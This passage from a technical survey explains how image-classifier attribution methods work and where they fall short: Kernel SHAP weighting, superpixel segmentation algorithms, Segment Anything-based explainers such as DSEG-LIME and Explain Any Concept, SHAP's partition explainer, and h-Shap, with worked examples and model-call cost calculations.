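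Unlike the Shapley value, the narrow kernel can separate the two classifiers, because most of its weight falls on copies with few hidden pieces, where only the strict classifier's output drops. But its coefficients are not shares of the prediction, because they add up to 0.22 for one classifier and 1.60 for the other, although both outputs rise by exactly 1 between the empty image and the full photograph.

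### The weighting that recovers Shapley values

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, keeps LIME's procedure but drops the penalty and replaces the weights. With n regions, a copy that shows only the regions in S gets the weight

$$\pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

This weight depends only on the number of visible regions. It is infinite for the fully masked image and for the original, so the linear model has to match the network's output on those two images exactly. Among the other copies, those that show almost nothing or almost everything get the largest weights. With ten regions, a copy with one visible or one hidden region has a weight of 0.1, while a copy with five visible regions has a weight of 0.0014.

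The four properties of the Shapley value explain why the formula looks like this. Matching the two end points makes the coefficients add up to the prediction minus the baseline output, which is efficiency. Least-squares coefficients depend linearly on the outputs, and weights based only on the number of visible regions treat all regions alike, so linearity and symmetry hold for any weights of this kind. Only the null-player property is left. Suppose there are three regions, the first two together produce an output of 1, and the third never adds anything. If copies with one visible region have weight w₁ and copies with two have weight w₂, the third region's coefficient is

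$$\frac{w_1-w_2}{3\,(w_1+w_2)}$$

and it is zero only if the two weights are equal. Kernel SHAP's formula gives 1/3 for both. LIME's kernel with σ = 1 would give the idle region −0.15, even with the end points matched. For any number of regions, Kernel SHAP's weights are, up to a common factor, the only ones based on size that give every idle region a zero. Since no other rule than Shapley's has all four properties, the fit returns Shapley values.

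The result is exact if the fit uses all 2ⁿ copies. When there are too many regions for that, Kernel SHAP fits only a sample of them, so its scores are estimates. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) instead approximates the Shapley values of image segments by sampling coalitions from a segment's neighbours.

### How segmentation algorithms place the borders

Neither weighting affects where the regions lie. LIME's default segmentation algorithm is quickshift (*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, 2019). It treats each pixel as a point with a colour and a position and estimates how densely other points surround it. It then links every pixel to the nearest one in a denser neighbourhood and cuts all links longer than a maximum distance. Pixels that are still linked form a region. If a brown dog lies on a brown sofa, links across the dog's outline are short enough to keep,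 so a region can include parts of both.

SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) starts from evenly spaced centres. It assigns each pixel to the nearby centre that is closest in colour and position, moves each centre to the middle of its pixels, and repeats. Where the colours barely differ, position determines the assignment, so the border runs about halfway between two centres even if the dog's outline lies elsewhere.

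Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's 2004 algorithm starts with single pixels and merges neighbours, the most similar first. It joins two regions if the smallest difference along their common border is no larger than the differences inside each of them, plus a tolerance that shrinks as regions grow. Because only the smallest border difference counts, one weak spot in the dog's outline can be enough to merge the whole dog with the sofa.

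Compact watershed treats the strength of colour changes as height, so that sharp edges become ridges, and floods this landscape from a set of markers. Borders form where two floods meet. A faint outline is a low ridge, so a flood that starts on the sofa can spill over it into the dog. A compactness setting keeps the regions rounded, which pushes borders near faint edges towards the midpoint between markers.

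Only SLIC and watershed let the user set the number of regions directly. With the other two, the number depends on the photograph, so a user who wants about ten players has to try several settings. The defaults in the table are visualime's.

| Method | Setting that controls the number of regions | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | kernel size and maximum distance; larger values give fewer regions | 5 and 6 |
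| SLIC | number of segments, met approximately | 250 |
| Felzenszwalb | scale and minimum size; larger values give fewer regions | 250 and 45 |
| Compact watershed | number of markers, one region each | 250 |
| Vision transformer patches | patch size, relative to the size of the image | fixed by the model |

With 250 regions, LIME needs several hundred copies just to estimate the coefficients.

The method in the last row needs no segmentation algorithm. A vision transformer cuts its input into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes tokens. An explainer can use these patches as players. A 224×224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches has 196 of them, too many to compute exact Shapley values, so the explainer has to estimate the values by sampling or merge neighbouring patches into larger squares. Patch borders don't follow the outlines of objects, whether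 sharp or faint.

The advantage of patches is cleaner masking. The explainer can leave a patch out of the transformer's input sequence instead of painting it grey, and it never hides only part of a patch. Superpixel borders cut through patches, so hiding a superpixel leaves some patches part image and part filler.

### Regions drawn by hand

Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) let the user place the important borders in *LIMEcraft*. They had found that LIME's automatic superpixels fail when one object partly covers another, when the image is noisy, and on patterns such as zebra stripes. X-rays are also difficult, because neighbouring organs differ little in brightness. The user draws an outline or uploads a mask, such as a radiologist's marking of a lung lesion. K-means clustering then divides the inside and the outside separately, so no region crosses the outline. The tool suggests a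 number of regions for each side that makes them all about the same size, and the user can ask for more detail inside.

The user can also edit the outlined area and see how the prediction changes. Hryniewska and colleagues tried this on a photograph of a mole, with a network that sorts skin lesions into seven classes at 64.6% accuracy. The network gave the correct class a probability of 54.79%. After they recoloured the lesion, it gave 99.80% to a different benign class. Removing the hairs from the picture lowered the correct class to 33.54% and made melanoma the most probable one. That change of diagnosis is serious, and the hairs have no bearing on the disease, though *LIMEcraft* describes their effect as not drastic. This is one image and one rather weak classifier, but it illustrates how hand-drawn regions let the user test a specific suspicion. They are also the least automatic option,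 and they can only test what the user thought to outline.

### Why Segment Anything masks are not yet players

Segment Anything, a model that Meta released in 2023, can outline most objects in a photograph without help. To cover a whole image, it proposes masks for whatever lies at each point of a grid. A point on a car door may produce a mask of the door and another of the entire car. The masks therefore overlap, and some pixels, often in the background, lie in no mask, so the masks don't form a partition, in which every pixel belongs to exactly one region.

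Overlapping regions distort the scores even in an additive model. Suppose a door adds 0.6 to the output "car" and the rest of the car adds 0.4. As two separate regions they score 0.6 and 0.4. If the players are instead the raw masks "door" and "car", where the car mask includes the door, the door adds 0.6 when it enters first and nothing when the car is already there. The door then scores 0.3 and the car 0.7. The previous section's finding that grouping cannot change the scores of an additive model assumes that no pixel belongs to two players.

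When masks overlap, the value function is ambiguous because "only the players in S are visible" can reasonably be read in more than one way. Suppose a car mask contains a door mask, and the model outputs 1 only when both the door and the rest of the car are visible. If the explainer keeps every pixel that lies in some visible mask, the car mask alone shows everything, so the car scores 1 and the door scores 0. If it instead hides every pixel that lies in some hidden mask, hiding either mask removes the door, so each scores 1/2.

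Pixels that no mask covers cause a different problem. If they always stay visible, the empty coalition still shows part of the image, and if they are always hidden, the full coalition is missing part of it. Either way, the scores do not add up to the prediction minus the baseline output, and any evidence in those pixels gets no score.

An explainer therefore has to settle which level of nested masks to use and how to assign shared and uncovered pixels before the Shapley calculation is well defined. Knab and colleagues do this in DSEG-LIME. They first discard masks smaller than 500 pixels. For each pair of masks, they compute what share of one lies inside the other, and if the share exceeds a threshold, they place the first under the second in a tree. Only the largest masks, at the top of the tree, become regions. Each uncovered area then joins its nearest region. This gives LIME a partition,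 but a person's region may include some of the wall behind them, and anything smaller than 500 pixels ends up in a larger neighbour. Two masks that overlap by less than the threshold stay side by side in the tree, so their shared pixels still have to be assigned to one of them.

*LCE* (2024), an explainer for ultrasound images, does less to remove overlap. It discards the smaller of two masks only if they overlap by more than 90%, so smaller overlaps remain. *LCE* hides regions by making them black, but reports that its classifier gave an entirely black image a 96% probability of showing a benign tumour. Shapley values for the benign class are not meaningful with this baseline, however good the masks are.

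### Explain Any Concept

*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to compute Shapley values over Segment Anything masks. Its value function is the model's output after masking all concepts outside the coalition S, so pixels shared by a concept in S and one outside it are hidden. The main text describes no step that makes the masks disjoint or covers the pixels they leave out.

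Most of the design is meant to reduce computing time. For each photograph, they train a small substitute network whose input is the row of ones and zeros. A linear part maps the row to the features that the original network would have computed in its last layer, and a frozen copy of the original's final layer turns these features into class probabilities. They train the substitute on the original network's outputs for some masked copies of the photograph. The substitute then replaces the original in a Shapley estimate with 50,000 random samples. Running the original network on the same samples took more than 24 hours for one image.

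An exact calculation would often have taken less computation. Fifteen regions have 32,768 coalitions, fewer than the 50,000 samples. *LCE* calculates Shapley values exactly by limiting the number of concepts in advance, so it needs neither sampling nor a substitute network.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-50 network with photographs from the ImageNet and COCO collections. They ran the competing methods on SLIC-type superpixels. The scores are areas under the insertion and deletion curves, given as percentages.

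| Method | ImageNet insertion (higher is better) | ImageNet deletion (lower is better) | COCO insertion | COCO deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain Any Concept | 83.4 | 23.8 | 83.4 | 16.6 |
| LIME | 76.6 | 25.3 | 79.0 | 17.3 |
| DeepLIFT (uses gradients) | 75.2 | 25.3 | 78.2 | 17.0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 64.5 | 26.6 | 54.6 | 20.1 |

The lead is clear on insertion and small on deletion. The competing methods had neither the masks nor the substitute network, so the table cannot separate the effects of the two. A second experiment kept the masks and varied the substitute. When a plain linear model replaced it, the insertion score fell from 81.8 to 78.1 on ImageNet and from 87.1 to 74.9 on COCO. So the substitute accounts for some of the lead, perhaps a lot of it on COCO. The share due to the masks remains unknown because scores cannot be compared across the two experiments, in which even the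 full method scores differently (23.8 and 12.5 for deletion on ImageNet).

Six graduate students also judged explanations of 200 photographs. Three students looked at each photograph and picked the most understandable of eight explanations. At least two of the three agreed on 184 photographs, and they chose Explain Any Concept for 137 of these. DeepLIFT was second with 13. People evidently like explanations that use whole objects, but their choices are not evidence of whether the model uses whole objects.

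### DSEG-LIME

DSEG-LIME combines the cleaned-up partition with LIME's regression, so its scores are not Shapley values. Its experiments are still informative here because they vary only the regions. Knab and colleagues selected 100 images, explained the predictions of the network EfficientNetB4 on them, and tuned the four classical algorithms to produce about as many regions as Segment Anything did, 21 on average. Each explanation used 256 copies and highlighted up to three regions. The results for plain LIME were as follows.

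| Regions from | Images where removing the highlight changes the prediction | Images where the highlight alone preserves it | Area highlighted | Rating by participants (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | 72 | 77 | 17% | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 15% | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 12% | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 12% | 3.25 |
| Compact watershed | 44 | 79 | 12% | 2.59 |

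The large gap is in the removal test, most likely because a Segment Anything region usually contains the whole object, while the other algorithms split the object over several regions and the highlight shows only three. Segment Anything also highlights a somewhat larger area, and removing more of a picture is more likely to change the prediction. Area probably explains little of the gap, though, because SLIC covers more than watershed and does worse. In the opposite test, where only the highlight stays visible, the five algorithms score similarly, with watershed slightly ahead.

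A third test is a deletion curve that stops when the predicted class changes. With plain LIME, Segment Anything scored worse than SLIC (1.12 against 0.81, where lower is better). With three newer variants of LIME's regression, its score improved to between 0.44 and 0.50. Plain LIME's ranking of regions therefore seems less reliable than its choice of the top few.

The ratings come from 87 participants, 59 of them recruited online and 28 from around the research group. For each of 20 images, they ranked five explanations by how well each one explained the predicted concept. This instruction favours highlights that follow the object's outline, as Segment Anything's do by design.

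For a vision transformer with 384×384 inputs, the same comparison gave a smaller advantage in the removal test, 82 images against 74 for SLIC. On ResNet-101, Knab and colleagues also compared DSEG-LIME with Explain Any Concept, using 50 images. Removing the highlighted area changed the prediction in 38 images for Explain Any Concept and 27 for DSEG-LIME, and keeping only that area preserved it in 35 and 20, respectively. Explain Any Concept took 327 seconds per image, against 8 for DSEG-LIME. It also needs access to the network's final layer, which LIME does not. The comparison suggests that how the explainer uses the masks can matter as much as the masks, though the two methods also prepare them differently.

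Replacing Segment Anything with its 2024 successor, SAM 2, improved most of DSEG-LIME's scores again on a set of 50 images.

### What more model calls cannot repair

Fixed regions allow only a limited number of masked images, and once the explainer has evaluated them all, further model calls add no information. More calls reduce sampling error but not the error from badly placed borders. If the evidence is a small mark inside a large region, the method can only score the region as a whole.

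In an extreme case from Knab and colleagues, Segment Anything returned a single region for a whole photograph of a hermit crab that hardly stands out from the sand. A game with one player has only one possible score, the prediction minus the baseline output, which cannot show where the crab is. SLIC also uses position to divide an image, so it cut the photograph into several regions despite the faint outline, and LIME could then highlight part of the crab. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a limit that better borders would not remove. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, hiding any one region leaves the tint everywhere else.

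Recent work has mostly kept the single segmentation and improved the search over regions. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divide each ImageNet photograph into 64 regions with SLICO, a variant of SLIC. They do not compute Shapley values, which they consider only moderately faithful. One of their methods, TRACE, searches for the best set of k regions. It draws random sets, keeps those that score highest, and makes their regions more likely in the next draw. TRACE can find regions that matter only in combination, which an older greedy search can miss because it adds the best single region at each step. The greedy search also needs 2,080 model calls to rank 64 regions.

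Gu and colleagues also tested their sets on language models that accept images, using RePOPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a picture. Applying one TRACE mask corrected 94.44% of the selected wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96.00% of those from LLaVA-v1.5-7B. These corrections are stronger evidence that the sets affect the model's answers than high insertion scores are. Methods like this score well on insertion partly because their search maximises what the test measures, the model's output on the visible regions. However, TRACE can only choose among the 64 regions it starts with. Gu and colleagues found that coarser groups make the early search more stable but merge parts of the object with background.

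DSEG-LIME has an optional second round that revises the regions. It replaces the highest-scoring regions with the smaller masks inside them and runs LIME again. For an animal that is half horse and half zebra, the first round highlights the whole body and the second picks out the striped parts, which explains why the network chose "zebra". On the 100 test images, however, the second round lowered the results of the removal test from 72 to 45 and raised the time per image from 28.5 to 47.6 seconds. It can also use only the masks that Segment Anything proposed at the start. For a photograph of a banana there were no smaller masks, so both rounds gave the same explanation.

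## The SHAP library's partition explainer on images

When an explainer uses fixed regions, extra model calls eventually stop improving the explanation because the explainer cannot move a border or split a region. The partition explainer in the SHAP library starts with the whole image as a single block and uses its model calls to divide the blocks that affect the output most. According to *Partition explainer*, an older SHAP notebook, the library's general interface selects this explainer by default for images and text.

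### Rectangles and what fills them

The explainer divides a photograph into rectangular blocks by halving it across its longer side, then halving each half across its own longer side, and so on. A 224×224 photograph gives four blocks of 112×112 pixels after two rounds and 1,024 blocks of 7×7 after ten. If a side has an odd number of pixels, one half gets the extra row or column. The cuts depend only on the size of the image, so two photographs of the same size get the same tree.

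The tree divides even single pixels into their colour channels. The blogger e0hyl printed the tree that SHAP builds for a 5×5 colour image, and it has 75 leaves, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Explanations of full-sized photographs rarely get near that depth.

The user chooses what fills the hidden blocks, and the SHAP documentation lists three options. An array of fixed values, such as grey or the average training image, puts the same content into every photograph. The blur option replaces the hidden pixels with those from a blurred copy of the photograph, and two numbers set the size of the blurring window. Inpainting fills the hidden area from the visible pixels around it, using one of two standard algorithms (Telea or Navier–Stokes).

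A pixel hidden by a fixed array or blur has the same content in every coalition, but an inpainted pixel's content depends on which other blocks are visible. If the left half of a dog is visible, the algorithm may continue its fur into the hidden right half, and revealing the real right half then adds less than it would if the hidden half were grey.

Inpainting is also slow. In the SHAP tutorial for images, a run with inpainting took 3.4 seconds per image for 100 model calls, while a run with blur took 5.9 seconds for 5,000 calls. The inpainting time may include some start-up time, but the blur run made fifty times as many calls.

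### Splitting a block

To score a block T, the explainer compares two images that differ only in T. Both show the same set Q of other blocks, called the context, and one of them also shows T. The difference v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q) is what T adds in that context. When the explainer splits T into halves T₁ and T₂, it scores each half once with the other half hidden and once with it visible, and it gives the two results equal weight. For a pixel i in T₁, this gives

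$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)$$

The recursion begins with the whole image and an empty context. When it reaches a block T that it cannot divide, in context Q, it shares v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q) equally among the block's pixels. Rashid and colleagues derived this formula in their appendix because they knew of no publication that contained it.

Each split needs only two new model calls. The explainer already has v(Q) and v(Q ∪ T), so it computes v(Q ∪ T₁) and v(Q ∪ T₂). These four outputs give each half's marginal contribution with and without the other half.

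For example, a landscape photograph of a dog could have its four quadrants as the end blocks. The first cut separates left from right, and the second cuts each half into top and bottom. The dog's head, in the top left quadrant, raises the output for "dog" by 0.4. The rest of the dog is in the bottom left and top right, and the output rises by another 0.3 when both are visible along with the head. A cat in the bottom right lowers the output by 0.1. All outputs are relative to the fully masked photograph, so the complete photograph has the value 0.6.

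After the first split, v is 0.4 with only the left half visible and −0.1 with only the right half visible. The left half adds 0.4 when the right half is hidden and 0.6 − (−0.1) = 0.7 when it is visible, so its score is the average, 0.55. The right half adds −0.1 when the left half is hidden and 0.2 when it is visible, so its score is 0.05. The explainer then splits each half twice, once with the other half hidden and once with it visible. This gives four contributions for each quadrant, each with weight 1/4.

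| Quadrant | Everything else hidden | Only its neighbour in the same half visible | Only the other half visible | Everything else visible | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.475 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Bottom right | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The scores add up to 0.6. The first split took two calls, the four later splits took eight, and the empty and complete photographs took one each. That makes 12 calls, compared with 16 for all coalitions of four quadrants. The explainer never evaluates the four images that show exactly one quadrant from each half.

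### What the whole tree costs

Let a(d) be the number of calls needed to expand a balanced tree through d rounds of splitting, leaving out the empty and the complete image. The first split takes two calls. It leaves two halves with two contexts each, which amounts to four smaller trees with one round fewer. Therefore

$$a(d)=4\,a(d-1)+2,\quad a(0)=0\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad a(d)=2\,(1+4+\dots+4^{d-1})=\tfrac23\,(4^d-1)$$

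For the four quadrants, d = 2 gives the 10 calls counted above. (The closed form in the ShapBPT appendix has d − 1 in the exponent, which would give no calls for a tree with one split.) A balanced tree with n end blocks has n = 2^d, so the number of calls is (2/3)(n² − 1), which matches the SHAP documentation's description of the runtime as quadratic in the number of features.

| Rounds of splitting | End blocks | Block size in a 224×224 image | Calls, with the empty and complete image |
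|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 112×112 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 56×56 | 172 |
| 5 | 32 | 28×56 | 684 |
| 6 | 64 | 28×28 | 2,732 |
| 8 | 256 | 14×14 | 43,692 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7×7 | 699,052 |

At one millisecond per call, the last row takes about 12 minutes. Splitting down to single pixels would take about 1.9 billion calls, or 22 days.

The number of model calls grows quadratically only if the tree is balanced. If every split separates a single end block from the rest, each round doubles the number of contexts, and the explainer makes 2ⁿ calls for n end blocks, as many as the ordinary Shapley formula requires. Halving rectangles keeps the tree balanced, but a tree built from the image's content can become lopsided, so the method that builds it has to prevent this.

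### Spending a limited budget

In practice, the explainer expands only part of the tree for a photograph. The user sets a maximum number of model calls, and the tutorial recommends 300 to 500. The default is 500 in an older copy of SHAP's source file *_partition.py*. Two of these calls go to the empty and the complete image, and the other 498 are enough for 249 splits. The current documentation lists the same recursive method with the same arguments, so the procedure has probably not changed much.

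The explainer keeps a queue of blocks waiting to be split. A block has a separate entry for each context, with a weight that halves at every level of the tree. The entry with the highest priority goes first, where

$$\text{priority}=|v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)|\times\text{weight}$$

The article by Rashid and colleagues describes the rule slightly differently, as splitting the block with the largest total score. But their program, ShapBPT (*Source code for shap_bpt.shap_bpt*), uses the same rule as SHAP, with the absolute change and a separate entry for each context. The explainer can therefore split a block in one context and leave it whole in another.

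When the budget runs out, every remaining entry keeps its weighted change as a score for the whole block. SHAP then passes this score down the tree in proportion to size, so all pixels in an unsplit block receive the same amount. In the dog photograph, a budget of six calls covers the empty and complete images, the first split and one more. The four waiting entries have these priorities:

- left half with the right half visible: 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.35
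- left half with the right half hidden: 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2
- right half with the left half visible: 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1
- right half with the left half hidden: 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05

The explainer splits the first entry and spreads the other three evenly.

| Quadrant | Shapley value, 16 calls | Full tree, 12 calls | Stopped after 6 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.375 |
| Bottom left | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.175 |
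| Top right | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| Bottom right | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.025 |

All three columns add up to 0.6. A split only redistributes a block's score among the pixels inside it, so the total is correct at every budget, and a correct total is no sign that the budget was large enough. After six calls the cat has a small positive score for "dog". Running the explainer again would not reveal the error either, because it comes from stopping early and not from random sampling. (The only random element in the code is a tie-breaker for entries with equal priority.)

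The resolution a budget allows depends on where the evidence lies in the photograph. If only one small area matters, the explainer can follow a single path down the tree, but the number of contexts still doubles at every level. Isolating one block d levels down in all its contexts takes 2(2^d − 1) calls. This is 510 calls for a 14×14 block in a 224×224 image, slightly more than the default budget, and up to 131,070 for a single pixel.

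The partition explainer is least efficient when a small piece of evidence lies at the centre of the photograph, where photographers often put their subject. The first two rounds of cuts meet there, so the evidence is split among four blocks, one in each quadrant, and the explainer has to follow four paths down the tree. At the 14×14 level, this takes 2,026 calls instead of 510. Rashid and colleagues built ShapBPT's tree from the colours of the image partly to reach the relevant area in fewer cuts.

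To use the hardware well, the explainer sends masked images to the model in batches and chooses all the splits in a batch before it sees any of the results. The tutorial uses batches of 50 images. For the first three rounds, the queue holds too few entries to fill a batch, so the explainer splits all of them regardless of priority. These rounds take 42 calls and cut the photograph into eight equal blocks. In the run with a budget of 100, that leaves 56 calls, or 28 splits, for the explainer to place where the output changes most.

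The map from this run is evidence that the area around the bird's neck matters, but it is too coarse to single out the bump over the neck, to which the tutorial attributes the label "American egret". The tutorial finds the bump highlighted in red "super pixels", but these are rectangles from the tree and do not follow the bird's outline. With 100 calls in batches of 50, the smallest block that the explainer can isolate in every context is 1/16 of the image. It chooses 25 of the 28 remaining splits in a single batch, all of them splits of the eight equal blocks. The last three splits can divide a sixteenth in only a few of its 16 contexts.

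The map's colours can also mislead, because they show each pixel's share of its block's score. Suppose a 56×56 block has a score of 0.3 and a 14×14 block has 0.05. The large block contributes six times as much to the prediction, but each of its pixels gets 0.3/3,136, or about 0.0001, while each pixel in the small block gets about 0.00026. The small block therefore looks more than twice as important. Part of this contrast comes only from where the explainer split the image. SHAP also returns the scores of the tree's blocks before it spreads them over the pixels, so users can see which blocks the explainer didn't finish dividing.

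The spreading is one reason SHAP uses other explainers for tables by default. According to the older notebook, a shared score makes sense for a contiguous piece of an image or text but can be undesirable for the columns of a table.

The source code also contains a mode that needs far fewer model calls. It scores each half of a block in only one context, with the other half either always hidden or always visible. The number of contexts then stays at one, so a tree with n end blocks takes 2(n − 1) calls, or 2,046 for 1,024 blocks. However, the program leaves any interaction between the two halves on the block itself and spreads it over the block's pixels by area. With the other half always hidden, the cat quadrant would score −0.025 instead of −0.1, because it receives a quarter of the 0.3 that the dog's three quadrants produce together.

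### Blocks whose parts cancel

A block's priority depends only on its net effect. Suppose a block contains a dog's face, which raises the output by 0.3, and a cat's face, which lowers it by 0.3, whatever else is visible. Showing or hiding the whole block then changes nothing, so its priority is 0 and it goes behind every entry that has any effect. Unless the budget is very large, the block stays whole and both faces score 0, the same as an empty patch of wall.

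Parts of a block rarely cancel exactly, but near-cancellation has the same result. After three rounds of splitting, each entry has a weight of 1/8. Suppose one block contains parts that almost cancel, with a net effect of 0.01, so its entries have a priority of 0.00125. Another contains a small patch that adds 0.4 in every context, so its entries have a priority of 0.05. Each further split around the patch halves that priority, which falls below 0.00125 only after six more rounds. Those rounds take 1,008 calls, so with the default budget of 500, the explainer never splits the first block.

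A low priority is harmless if no part of the image ever lowers the output. In that case, v(Q ∪ T₁) lies between v(Q) and v(Q ∪ T), so if those two are equal, no part of T adds anything in that context. The problem therefore arises when a photograph contains evidence both for and against a class. This is common when similar classes compete, because classifiers usually produce probabilities with softmax, which makes them sum to 1, so evidence for "cat" lowers the probability of "dog".

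The batch size and the list of classes to explain can each cause such a block to be split by accident. Large blocks get split in the first rounds if the batches are big enough, as in the tutorial. The program also uses the largest change across all the listed classes, so a block that cancels for "dog" still gets split if "cat" is on the list and the model's output for "cat" changes a lot. As a result, adding or removing another class can change the map for "dog" even though the model's output for "dog" is the same.

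### Owen values and the name on the output

SHAP's documentation describes the partition explainer's output as both Shapley values and Owen values, which are different quantities. It says the explainer "computes Shapley values recursively through a hierarchy of features", and adds in the same sentence that the hierarchy "results in the Owen values from game theory". The library's plots and variable names refer to "SHAP values". SHAP's *Exact explainer* page separates Shapley and Owen values more clearly, with one heading for independent (Shapley value) masking and another for partition (Owen value) masking. Teneggi and colleagues more cautiously call the partition explainer's approach "inspired by Owen coefficients".

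Strictly, Owen's value has one level of groups, while the explainer nests groups inside groups, as Winter's value does. A contributor to the library made this objection on GitHub, arguing that the output is the Winter value of the hierarchy, and the code in SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* labels the partition explainer's results "binary winter values". "Nested Owen values" describes the same calculation. If the budget runs out early, the output is a truncated version of it. According to the older notebook, the partition explainer with an unlimited budget gives the same answer as SHAP's exact and permutation explainers. This holds when those two use the same tree, so the agreement does not mean that the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

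More calls bring the scores closer to the nested Owen values of this particular tree, which generally differ from the pixels' Shapley values. According to the documentation, the two agree for linear models, which have no interactions. As in the dog game, interactions between two pixels don't make the values differ either, but an interaction among three pixels always gives them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, because a two-way split has to put two of them on the same side.

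Recognising an object usually takes many pixels at once, so the partition explainer's scores can differ visibly from Shapley values. For example, a classifier might respond only when a whole dog is visible, and the first cut through a photograph might separate 2% of the dog's pixels, perhaps the tip of its nose, from the other 98%. The Shapley value gives every pixel of the dog the same score. The fully expanded tree gives the tip of the nose half the total, so its pixels score 49 times as much on average as those in the rest of the dog. The map would show a bright sliver along the middle of the photograph, which would disappear if the dog stood a little further to one side.

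According to the documentation, grouping also has the advantage that a block's total score doesn't depend on how the model behaves when only part of the block is visible. For columns of a table that always vary together, this avoids testing the model on some impossible combinations of values. For a photograph, the total for a rectangle never reflects how the classifier reacts to fragments of it. That is useful if the rectangle holds a complete object, but rectangles made by repeatedly halving the image do so only by chance.

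## h-Shap, a search of the image quadrant by quadrant

SHAP's partition explainer needs many model calls because it scores each block once for every combination of blocks that can be visible around it. h-Shap, short for Hierarchical Shap, scores a block only once, with the rest of the image masked. It also discards any block that seems irrelevant, together with everything inside it. Teneggi and colleagues posted the method in April 2021 and revised it in June 2022, and the journal version appeared that same year. The two shortcuts make h-Shap fast, and for one kind of classifier they don't change the result. For other classifiers, the search can return an empty map or leave out half the evidence.

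### The search step by step

Each game has four quadrants as players and takes 16 model calls. The search discards every quadrant with a score at or below a threshold τ and splits each of the others into four for a new game, with everything outside that quadrant masked. It stops when the blocks reach a minimum size s. Each pixel in the surviving blocks gets the score 1/|L|, where L is the set of all such pixels, and every other pixel gets 0.

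Suppose a blood smear of 1,024×1,024 pixels contains one infected cell, and a classifier outputs 1 if the cell is visible and 0 otherwise. If the cell lies in the top right quadrant, that quadrant gets a Shapley value of 1 and the other three get 0. This first round takes 16 model calls and eliminates three quarters of the image. Five rounds, or 80 calls, narrow the search to a block of 32×32 pixels.

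The method has two versions, which set the threshold τ differently. The depth-first version follows one branch to the end before starting the next, and compares every score with a fixed τ, such as 0. The breadth-first version finishes each level of the tree before starting the next, and sets τ to a percentile of that level's scores. Teneggi and colleagues use the 70th percentile in their experiments, which keeps roughly the top 30% of blocks, whatever the others contain. This removes a lot of noise but can also remove evidence. If every quadrant contains an infected cell, a real network will give the four quadrants similar but not identical scores, and the published rule will keep only the highest one or two, depending on how the software computes percentiles.

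### The assumption that makes the search exact

The guarantees for h-Shap come from multiple instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which one label covers a whole bag of items. The bag is positive if at least one item is, just as a blood smear is positive if at least one cell is infected. For h-Shap, the items are pixels, and Teneggi and colleagues assume that the model outputs 1 if at least one relevant pixel is visible and 0 otherwise. The lenient dog classifier works the same way, since it needs only the ear, the muzzle or the tail.

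Under this assumption, a quadrant without relevant pixels never changes the output, so it and all its parts score 0 and can be discarded without loss. If r of the four quadrants contain relevant pixels, each of those r scores 1/r. The only possible scores are therefore 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, and any fixed threshold that is at least 0 and below 1/4 gives the same result. If the search continues down to single pixels, it finds exactly the k relevant ones and gives each a score of 1/k. The ordinary Shapley values are the same, because the relevant pixels are interchangeable and all other pixels add nothing.

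The article also states the assumption in a looser form, in which an image is positive exactly when some subset of its pixels is positive on its own. This form is not enough for the guarantees. The strict dog classifier, which needs all three pieces of evidence, satisfies it because the complete photograph is a subset of itself, but h-Shap can fail badly on classifiers like this.

Teneggi and colleagues argue that a trained network satisfies the assumption if the true labelling rule does and the network approximates that rule well. High test accuracy is evidence of a good approximation only on complete images. When the search divides a 32×32 block of a 1,024×1,024 image, at least 99.9% of the network's input is filler, here the average of the training images. Teneggi and colleagues argue that this filler should do little harm, because a network that satisfies the assumption responds to a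 visible infected cell whatever surrounds it, and because cells far apart in a smear don't depend on each other. Both reasons are plausible for blood smears, but in a street scene a network may rely on the surroundings to recognise a small object.

The assumption also rules out evidence against a class. Suppose a photograph shows a dog in one quadrant and a cat in another. A classifier with competing classes gives "dog" a probability of 1 for the dog alone, 0.5 for both animals and 0 for the cat alone. The dog's quadrant scores 0.75 and the cat's −0.25, so h-Shap discards the cat's quadrant and continues with the dog's. The final map omits the cat, which halved the probability, and its scores add up to 1 rather than 0.5.

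### How many model calls the search needs

Let γ be the number of parts in each split, which is 4 for images. An image of n pixels takes log_γ(n) rounds of splitting to reach single pixels, and finding one relevant pixel takes one game per round. A game with γ players has 2^γ coalitions, each of which costs one model call. If there are k relevant pixels, the search therefore needs at most

$$2^{\gamma}\,k\,\log_{\gamma}(n)$$

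calls. An image of 1,024×1,024 pixels has n = 4¹⁰, so there are ten rounds of 16 calls, or 160 calls per relevant pixel. The partition explainer would need about 2.1 million calls to isolate one pixel in all its contexts.

The bound counts every path from the whole image to a relevant pixel separately, although neighbouring pixels share most of their path. Suppose the relevant pixels fill a 32×32 block that lines up with the grid. The bound for these 1,024 pixels is 163,840 calls. The search needs five games to reach the block and 341 inside it, or 346 games and 5,536 calls in total. If it stops at blocks of 32×32 pixels, it needs only the first five games. An implementation that stores its outputs can skip two calls in every game after the first, because the search has already run the model on the fully masked image and on the image with only the block being split left unmasked.

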